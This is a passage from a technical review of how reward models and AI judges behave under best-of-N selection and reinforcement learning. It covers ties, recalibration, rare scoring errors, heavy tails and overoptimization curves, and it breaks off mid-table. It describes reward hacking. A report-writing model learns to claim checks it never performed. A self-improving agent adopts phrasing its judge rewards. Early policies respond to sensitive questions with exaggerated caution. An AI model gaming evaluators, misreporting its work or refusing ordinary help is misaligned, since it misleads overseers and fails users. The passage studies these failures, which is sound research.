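Having only 20 possible scores doesn't by itself explain so many ties. If the judge had used all 20 equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied, so it must have given many answers to the same prompt the same score. In Landesberg's simulations, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels cut recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels cut it to 40.8%. Rounding scores into bands therefore makes exact calibration easier but removes information that could have helped with selection.

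One remedy is to score each answer several times and average the results. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29% and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the scoring only where the top scores were close gave 51.0% correct choices, with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

Another is pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which amounts to best-of-2. Differences in difficulty between prompts therefore cannot affect the choice. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs.

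| Method | Ties | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise judging | 3.9% | 61.2% |

Among pairs that had tied on separate scores but differed in reference score, the judge now chose one answer 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its verdicts were right. Evidently, it could already tell many of these answers apart. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

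The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test of best-of-4, in which the judge compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from separate scores and 12.3% from pairwise judging. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far from its 21.0% in the main test, so the two experiments can't be directly comparable. Still, the results give developers good reason to test pairwise judging at the N they plan to use.

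A judge's accuracy on pairs can also overstate its accuracy when it chooses among more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, found that accuracy dropped when a judge had to pick one verified result from among four to seven flawed ones. Some drop is inevitable. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right about 80% of pairs would prefer the verified result to all four flawed ones only 41% of the time.

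Breaking ties helps only if the judge's preference is right more often than not. If the judge in the installation and billing example had given every answer to a question the same score, 50% of the company's answers would still have been correct. Forcing the judge to break those ties using its preference for answers without caveats would lower that share.

### What recalibration can change

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so recalibrating them with a strictly increasing function, which preserves that order, cannot change what it selects.

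Some common methods, such as isotonic regression, fit a curve that never decreases but may have flat stretches, which can turn different scores into ties. The ties lose information if the original order was right, but they can help if it was wrong, for instance where errors are confined to the highest scores. In the installation and billing example, these methods would change nothing because the pooled scores are already calibrated.

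Landesberg tested this on the five judges. Isotonic regression raised their overall correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points). Adding answer length to the calibration model let it reorder answers. This raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but agreement with the reference on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

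The comparison of 17 recalibration methods by Subasic and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Fourteen significantly reduced error against human ratings, but rank correlation stayed the same, even for the methods that could have changed the order. However, those correlations pool different items, so they don't directly show whether the same holds among answers to one prompt.

Order-preserving recalibration does change the result of training with a KL penalty, because that result also depends on the size of score differences. Suppose β = 0.2 and two answers score 0.9 and 0.7. Training multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by about 2.7. If recalibration lowers the first score to 0.75, that factor falls to about 1.3. Multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Other rescalings can act like a different kind of penalty.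 *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives an increasing, curved transformation of the reward that has the same effect on the optimum as switching to forward KL, which averages over the starting policy's outputs instead of the new policy's.

Rescaling can therefore make training gentler or more aggressive, but it can't always correct its direction. In the installation and billing example, training on any strictly increasing function of the score would still shift probability towards the worse answers.

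Recalibration also matters when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold, and pooled calibration can be enough for this. Suppose the developer generates one answer per question, sends it if it scores 0.6, and otherwise passes the question to a person. As long as the mix of questions stays the same, 60% of the answers sent will be correct. Zhou and colleagues similarly used differences between questions to decide how many answers to sample for each. They cut generated tokens by 82%, while the accuracy of a majority vote fell from 78.7% to 78.4%.

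The threshold stops working as intended if the company keeps generating answers until one passes. Every question eventually gets an answer that scores 0.6, including the billing questions, where only 15% of such answers are correct. The share of correct answers across all questions falls to 40%, the same as for best-of-N with a very large N.

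## Rare scoring errors under best-of-N

An evaluator that is badly wrong about one output in a thousand can still have a very low calibration error. But if those outputs get the highest scores, best-of-N with a large enough N will select one of them most of the time.

### Why only the top scores matter

An answer's quantile, u, is the probability that a random answer from the chatbot to the same question scores lower. If there are no ties, a randomly drawn answer is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1.

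Best-of-N selects an answer with a quantile below u only if all N draws fall below u, which has probability u^N. The density of the selected quantile is the derivative of this, N u^(N−1). If Q(u) is the average true value of answers at quantile u, then after selection

average true value = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

At N = 1 the density is flat, so the formula gives the ordinary average. At N = 64, 47% of selected answers come from the top 1% of scores and only about one in 850 comes from the bottom 90%, so the evaluator could rank the bottom 90% at random with almost no effect on the result.

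Drawing one more answer after the first N changes the selection only if the new answer scores higher than the best of them, and both answers then usually lie near quantile 1 − 1/N. The extra draw can lower average true value only if Q falls somewhere, and the effect depends mostly on whether Q falls near that quantile. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as N grows, average true value cannot change direction more often than Q does.

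*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that, as N grows, average true value either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This can't be right in general. Suppose that an answer at quantile u is worth u, except that answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles are worthless. Average true value then rises to 0.52 at N = 3, falls to 0.28 at N = 23, and rises again to 0.63 at N = 100. A developer who stopped at the first drop would miss the later improvement. Stopping there is safe only if Q has a single peak.

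### A faulty slice

Now suppose that for each question, 99.9% of answers have accurate scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 0.1% are worthless but score 1.0, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the judge always rewards.

| N | Selected from the faulty slice | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
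| 64 | 6% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The second column is 1 − 0.999^N, the probability that at least one of the N draws comes from the slice. Average true value peaks at N = 31, when the slice supplies only 3% of selected answers. By then the good answers are so good that more draws improve them little. At about N = 700, selection becomes worse than picking an answer at random, even though the average score has risen with N throughout.

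The slice adds only 0.001 to the calibration error, because it holds 0.1% of answers and each one's score is off by 1. The maximum calibration error can also be small. If the company uses ten score bands, the slice makes up 1% of the top band and creates a gap of only 0.01 there.

A random audit could easily miss the slice too. The company would need to label about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one from it. At N = 1,000, its experts would have the same chance after checking only three selected answers, and a worthless answer with a perfect score would be hard for them to overlook. The company would still have to generate and score 3,000 answers.

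The selected answers must come from best-of-N with N at least as large as the company plans to use. If true value lies between 0 and 1, a fault in the top fraction δ of scores can change the average after selection by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For the faulty slice, this limit is about 0.03 at N = 32, a change that a test with a few hundred questions would probably not detect. Gui and colleagues conclude that no test on a finite pool of answers can rule out a fall in true value at some larger N.

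Khalaf and colleagues built a similar example from 60,000 real responses to one prompt. They treated a reward model's scores as correct except at the top, where they made true value fall as the score rose. As N grew, best-of-N first improved true value and then reduced it. When only the top 5% of responses were mis-scored, a softer selection rule, tuned with their HedgeTune algorithm, did about 10% better than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

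### Selection multiplies calibration error by at most N

The faulty slice is close to the worst case for its calibration error. For one question, let e(s) be the distance between a score s and the average true value of answers with that score. The calibration error is the average of e(S) over ordinary answers. Best-of-N changes how often each score occurs but not the average true value at that score, so e(s) stays the same. The calibration error among selected answers is therefore

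E_N[e(S)] = E₀[w(S) × e(S)] ≤ N × E₀[e(S)],

where w is the density ratio. Without ties, w = N u^(N−1), which is never more than N. If several answers share a score, the ratio given earlier for best-of-N expands to

w = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2) F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1),

where F is the share of answers that score s or less and F⁻ the share that score strictly less. This sum has N terms, none greater than 1, so the bound still holds.

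The average score and average true value of selected answers differ by at most this error. In the faulty-slice example at N = 64, the bound is 0.064 and the actual difference is 0.062. At N = 1,000, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, because a score between 0 and 1 can never be wrong by more than 1.

For real judges the bound becomes useless much sooner. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a calibration error of 0.074 for their judge, which would give a bound above 1 at N = 14. To guarantee an average score error of at most 0.02 at N = 64, a developer would need a calibration error of about 0.0003 before selection, and confirming that by random sampling would take millions of labels. The calibration error must also be measured within each question and then averaged. The judge in the installation and billing example had a pooled error of zero, so a bound based on that error would be zero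 for any N, but selection made its scores wrong by up to 0.2.

A similar bound holds for ranking errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) considers how often a reward model and the true standard rank two ordinary outputs differently. When one of the two is a best-of-N selection, the rankings differ at most N times as often. The paper also describes a simple way to stop this factor growing, which is to draw at random from the top 1/M of scores. No output then becomes more than M times as likely, however large N is. With M = 10 and very large N, the faulty slice would supply 1% of selected answers, and average true value would be 0.94, the same as at the best N in the table.

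### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

In the examples so far, a few scores were completely wrong and the rest were accurate. Gui and colleagues also study evaluators whose every score contains some error. In their basic model, each score is the answer's true value, which has a fixed maximum, plus an independent random error. An answer can get an extremely high score because it is very good or because its error is very large. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

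Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. A correct answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong one scores s when its error is s. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are therefore p(s − 1) / p(s), where p is the density of the errors. The table gives the share of answers that are correct at three scores, for four kinds of error.

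| Errors | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Share correct as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian) | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off at 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | Peaks, then returns to 50% |
| Normal, but twice as wide for wrong answers | 67% | 14% | almost 0% | Eventually falls towards 0% |

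When scoring errors follow a normal distribution, larger errors become rare so quickly that the highest scores belong almost entirely to correct answers. Accuracy improves slowly as N increases, though, because the highest of N scores grows only with the square root of log N. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and more large errors. With Laplace errors, each extra point above a score of 1 makes correct and wrong answers rarer by the same factor, so a higher score no longer means an answer is more likely to be correct.

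Student's t is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is very weak evidence about whether the answer is correct. Selecting by such scores returns the chatbot to its starting average of 50%. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N for the case in the table is 11. The resulting rise and fall resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems when training with a KL penalty.

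In the last row, all errors are normally distributed, but the evaluator's scores vary more for wrong answers. Most wrong answers still score lower than most correct ones, but the highest scores belong almost entirely to wrong answers, so hard selection ends up below the starting average. This seems plausible for real evaluators, since answers can be wrong in many ways and a few may look excellent.

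Gui and colleagues find that, for independent errors, if the logarithm of the error density is concave, average true value never falls as N grows, whatever the mix of good and bad answers. For any other error density, there is some mix for which a higher score means a lower chance of being correct. If even a small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normal, the average eventually returns to its starting value as N grows, and a smaller share only delays this.

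A calibrated evaluator would avoid the falls in the last two rows by reversing the order of the highest scores. Under Student's t errors, it would convert a raw score of 10 to 0.60 and a raw score of 4 to 0.71, so best-of-N would prefer the answer with the raw score of 4. Learning this correction requires enough labels at extreme scores to show that the calibrated score should fall as the raw score rises there.

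### Simulations and a failure on mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, combining nine kinds of error, three distributions of true value and six levels of correlation between score and true value. Each setting had 20,000 pools of 512 candidates. In the 54 settings that best matched the theory, average true value began to fall in 24 and rose throughout in 20. In the other 10, it levelled off or the result was unclear.

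With normal errors, true value never fell as N grew, but with the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, it fell at every level of correlation. A better evaluator delayed the fall and made it smaller. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With one distribution whose tails were only slightly heavy, true value kept rising up to N = 512, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall.

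In another 12 settings, the size of the errors depended on true value. Errors were largest on bad outputs in six of these, and in four of those six, average true value began to fall by N = 512. In the worst case, it ended below the average for random selection. In one of the four, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet average true value fell by 0.6 standard deviations after N = 32. Good overall ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest scores are reliable.

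The next experiment used real reward models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored each answer twice, with and without the question. When the reward models saw the question, the researchers found no statistically clear fall for any of them up to N = 256.

The one clear failure came from the Tulu 3 reward model on MATH-500 when it scored answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often than average when the question was included.

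The unusual format of the answer-only test seems to have played a large part in the fall in accuracy. The test removed the question, but it also presented the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. When the researchers restored the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the clear fall disappeared. Accuracy peaked at N = 96, and the later drop of 0.8 points could have been chance. Shuffling the questions, so that each answer appeared with the wrong one, also produced no clear fall. A developer could introduce a similar formatting fault by accident.

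This failure also affected too many scores to be a rare error like the faulty slice. A peak at N = 3 or 4 means Q turns down at roughly the 75th percentile, so the fault affected about the top quarter of scores. The reward model ranked only 58% of pairs correctly without the question, compared with 74% with it.

### Sixty-five public cases

To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. The benchmark includes 32 responses to each prompt, from four language models, on five kinds of task: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Thirteen reward models had scored the responses, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

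The researchers compared the share of correct responses among each prompt's four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32. The top four had a higher share in 59 of the 65 pairs. The six exceptions all involved programming.

| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Top eighth compared with average (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
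| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For the last four reward models, any amount of selection did worse than picking a program at random. Those four also ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, so their errors were not confined to the highest-scoring programs. Wrong programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether polish caused the high scores.

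The fault also depended on which model had written the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the eighth that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points better than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku it was 12.7 points worse. The other five reward models in the table were also reliable on programs by some models and misleading on programs by others. A developer who has checked the highest scores on one model's programs therefore has to check again after switching to another model.

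Gui and colleagues turned the comparison into a rule for limiting N. They split the prompts into two halves. If the top eighth is worse than average on one half, the rule caps N at the value that worked best there, and the other half is used to test whether the cap helped. Switching the halves gave 130 tests, and a cap clearly helped in nine, eight of them in programming. The tail comparison picked out these nine with an AUROC of 0.98. Rank accuracy did about as well, at 0.97, which is unsurprising because the reward models with bad tails were also bad at ranking overall.

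Over all 65 pairs, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points compared with always using N = 32. In the six programming cases, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points. A softer selection rule with a tuned strength gained 0.68 and 9.2 points respectively, so the evidence doesn't favour either method.

The spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.36, because it measures how extreme the scores are, not whether the answers are correct. By contrast, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the shape of the scores' tail to decide how strongly to select. The method needs no labels, but the researchers could not test it on the PPE data, which lacks the normalized scores it requires.

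Failures at the top of the range were therefore rare in this sample. But most of the reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and 32 responses per prompt are too few to reveal a fault as rare as one in a thousand.

### Thresholds that stop working after selection

Because scores are imperfect, a developer might deliver only answers that score above a threshold chosen to keep the error rate low. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested whether such thresholds still keep the error rate low under best-of-N. Two small Qwen models wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and two evaluators predicted whether each solution was correct. One evaluator used the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, and the other, a "probe", used the model's internal activations.

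Balaji set each threshold using randomly drawn solutions to half of the problems, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below about 10% for one model and 16% for the other. Balaji then used the same thresholds to decide which best-of-N selections to accept on the remaining problems.

| Model | Evaluator | Error ÷ target, N = 1 | Error ÷ target, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
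| Qwen3-4B | Word probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Word probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In three of the four cases, selection pushed the error rate from below the target to above it. The exception was the only case in which accuracy kept improving as N grew. These ratios come from a minority of trials, because the method sets a threshold only when the labels provide strong enough evidence. With 74 or 122 labelled problems, it set one in 3% to 14% of trials.

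Setting the threshold using best-of-N selections restores the statistical guarantee, because the calibration data then match the answers the developer delivers. But at N = 32, the method accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average in three of the four cases. A developer who wants the guarantee and a useful acceptance rate would need many more labels, a better evaluator, or both.

### A robot that trusts a faulty simulator

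Best-of-N can also be used to choose physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to move objects without touching obstacles or people's hands. At each decision, a trained policy proposed N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence, scored it for progress and safety, and selected the one with the highest total score.

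The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The robot's actual environment stayed the same. They ran each task ten times for every fault and every N, and averaged the results.

| Verifier | N | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
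|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty (average of three) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, searching with a faulty verifier helped a little, achieving about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. "Perfect" means only that the simulation was accurate. The score still covered only the next five control steps, which may be why even this verifier gained almost nothing beyond N = 5.

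Some tasks went much worse. In a group of difficult tasks near people, with the simulated arm responding too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot placed a banana, with the verifier in use and the arm responding weakly, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and the banana figures rest on ten runs each. The pattern in the tasks near people held when they increased the runs per task from 10 to 18.

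With more candidates, the verifier also missed more unsafe actions. On 40 of the tasks, the researchers counted the selected actions that the verifier predicted were safe but that broke a safety rule in an accurate simulation. The count rose from 17 to 50 as N grew when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter that rejects actions predicted to be unsafe would not have stopped any of these actions.

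For the position errors, the researchers applied such a filter to saved decisions, and the number of missed unsafe actions rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. This comparison is less clean because the filter left no candidate at 268 decisions at N = 5, which the researchers excluded, but always left at least one at N = 75. Some of the increase may therefore come from difficult decisions that were counted only at larger N.

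The study tested two remedies at N = 75. The first, soft selection, picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score / σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores at one decision. Soft selection is close to ordinary best-of-N when β is large, and it picks every candidate with equal probability when β = 0.

| Fault | β | Safe completion, best-of-N → soft | Violations, best-of-N → soft |
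|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

These improvements are modest and probably overstated, because the table shows a favourable β for each fault, chosen using the same runs that measured its effect. With 600 runs per setting, each completion rate also has a margin of error of about 3 points. No single β worked best for every fault.

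The second remedy changed how much safety and progress counted in the total score. It followed the method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) for calibrating the weights of combined reward models. Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each fault, using cases where they knew every candidate's accurate score, and combined the fitted weights with soft selection at β = 16.

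The new weights raised safe completion from 34 to 43 of 50 runs in the difficult tasks near people, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across the 57 tasks not used for fitting. When the arm responded too weakly, they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The new weights also made selection sharper or softer, so these results don't isolate the effect of rebalancing safety and progress.

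The fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero for the position errors. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same 60 tasks.

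## Reinforcement learning against a calibrated evaluator

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so it can make a rare output thousands of times more common. It can also teach the policy to combine features of its outputs in ways that were almost absent when the developer calibrated the evaluator. Best-of-N can only pick from outputs that the policy already produces, and it cannot make any of them more than N times as likely as before.

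### Amplifying a rare error

Suppose a judge gives a score of 1.0 to 0.1% of a chatbot's answers to some question, although those answers are worthless. It gives the rest 0.5, and half of them are correct. The judge's calibration error is only 0.001.

The ideal KL-penalized policy weights each answer by exp(S/β). With β = 0.05, a worthless answer gains on an ordinary one by a factor of exp(0.5/0.05) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds of getting a worthless answer rise from 1 in 999 to about 22 to 1, so the policy produces one about 96% of the time. Its divergence from the starting policy is

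KL = 0.957 × log(0.957/0.001) + 0.043 × log(0.043/0.999) ≈ 6.4 nats.

At β = 0.05, the penalty for this change is 0.32 points, but the average score rises by 0.48, so the penalty doesn't prevent it. A divergence of 6.4 nats is also not unusually large, since OpenAI's researchers typically reached about 10.

| β | Worthless answers | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) | Best-of-N with the same share |
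|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | N = 12 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.5 | N ≈ 140 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 6.4 | N ≈ 3,100 |

Because there are only two scores, best-of-N with the N in the last column produces the same mix of answers as the trained policy, and therefore the same KL. (The general bound, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 7.0 nats for the last row.) Few developers would generate 3,100 answers to every question, but after training, the policy needs only one draw per answer. The strength of optimization is also easier to misjudge with reinforcement learning, because halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the factor by which worthless answers gain, from about 150 to 22,000.

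### Imitating the signs of quality

In the last example, the evaluator was wrong about some ordinary outputs. Training can also defeat an evaluator that is exactly calibrated on all ordinary outputs.

Suppose a model writes research reports. Half of its ordinary reports describe a careful check of the figures, and 80% of these are right. The other half describe no check, and 40% of these are right. A judge that reads the reports gives the first group a score of 0.8 and the second 0.4, so it is calibrated. The average score is 0.6, and 60% of all the reports are right.

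| Policy | Reports describing a check | Average score | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 50% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Best-of-N, large N | nearly 100% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Trained to write the description without the check | 100% | 0.8 | 60% |

Best-of-N does well because nearly all the reports it picks come from runs where the model checked its figures. Training might do equally well by teaching the model to check them more often. But it might only teach the model to write that it has checked them, and the judge's scores are the same in both cases.

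Reweighting by score alone would multiply the probability of every report that scores 0.8 by the same factor. But here, reports with a genuine check remain about half of all reports, while those with a false description grow from almost none to the other half. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary reports had contained a false description, such reports would become about 500 times as common, at a KL divergence of about 3 nats. If none had, the company could not have learned from any sample of ordinary reports how its judge would score false descriptions.

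Training can easily lead to this. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, raise the probability of everything in an output that scores above average. At first they reinforce the check and the description together. But the score depends only on the description, so the model can save work by skipping the check without lowering its score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

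Recalibrating the judge on the new reports would lower its score from 0.8 to 0.6. The judge would be calibrated again, but it would give every report the same score, so it could no longer help the company choose between them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a self-improving agent raised its score by adopting phrasing the judge scored highly, while its precision at identifying defects did not change. The judge's calibration was also fragile. It exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories the developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

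### Anthropic's preference models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic checked the calibration of their evaluators and then trained against them. The evaluators were preference models, which score single responses but learn from people's choices between pairs. If a preference model is well calibrated, people will prefer a response that scores Δ points more than another with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), which is 73% for a one-point lead.

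On held-out comparisons, preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers inferred that if training reached a certain score, people would prefer the resulting model at a predictable rate. They limited this inference to outputs like those in the training data and to the range of scores they had checked. In the same paper, they reported that it failed at higher scores.

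To study the breakdown without collecting new human judgments, they split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave the higher average score. Larger preference models were more robust. This test can miss problems because two models trained on similar data may share the same errors. In a more direct check, crowdworkers preferred the trained policies, but not at the rates the preference models predicted.

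The reliability of the scores also depended on the kind of prompt. An earlier set of policies responded to almost any sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as by telling users to seek therapy if they expressed the slightest displeasure. These policies' scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data on prompts meant to elicit harmful responses, but were still well within the usual range on ordinary requests for help. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

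Bai and colleagues attributed the poor calibration at high scores to a lack of data there. To address this, they deployed their best policies, collected new human comparisons of those policies' responses, retrained the preference models and then trained new policies. They repeated this process roughly weekly for about five weeks. To check whether any improvement came only from having more data, they compared two training runs with datasets of equal size, one of which came partly from the later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on that mixed dataset.

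Even after relabelling, the final preference model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between responses from the original model, but on only 67% of those between responses from trained policies. As responses improve, the differences between them become harder to judge. Training also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so the researchers deployed several versions at once to keep the new data diverse.

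### Fitted curves for overoptimization

Human labels are too expensive for measuring true value throughout many training runs, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held out 10% of these for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against the small models and measured the result with the gold model.

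Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. In both formulas, the first term is the benefit of optimization, and the second is the growing loss from the reward model's errors. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since KL is the square of d, the whole gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

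The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. At the same KL, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-N, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. At the same reward-model score, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

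Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data were equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. If this were true in general, developers could predict robustness from an ordinary test set, but recent experiments with language-model judges mostly suggest that it is not.

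### Heavy-tailed scores

The amplification example needed 6.4 nats of KL, but a policy can reach an enormous average score with KL close to zero if scores have no upper limit and very high ones are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores.

The construction picks a high score t and raises the share of outputs that score above t to 1/t. These outputs alone contribute at least one point to the average score. The rest of the distribution stays almost the same, so if the high scores are due to errors, true value barely changes. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare the high-scoring outputs were originally. The table compares a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, with an exponential distribution, where it is e^−t.

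| Score t | Share of outputs raised above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average score falls toward zero as t rises. Replacing 1/t with a larger share, such as 1,000/t, can raise the average score to any level, and the divergence still tends to zero. With the exponential tail, the divergence never falls much below one nat per point gained. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper bound, true value and the error are independent, and both are light-tailed.

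These theorems show that bad policies with a high score and a low KL exist, but an actual training run may not find them. The researchers think the score and the KL are more likely to grow large together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On text written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B model were approximately normal. An automated search found some high-scoring text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. The positive result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which is probably not true of real reward models.

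Restricting the evaluator's scores to between 0 and 1 prevents this failure, but not the one in the first example in this section, where no score exceeded 1.

### Measuring judges during training

Few papers report a judge's calibration error at each training step, but many report its average score alongside some measure of average true value. The difference between these averages is a lower bound on the judge's calibration error on the current policy's outputs.

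True value is usually an estimate too, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could compute it exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. To explain why a software policy had allowed or blocked an action, their models cited the features of the situation that led to the decision. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation's true value was higher when it cited the relevant features and left out the rest.

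The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against several flawed evaluators, starting from a true value of 0.731.

| Evaluator | Final score | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
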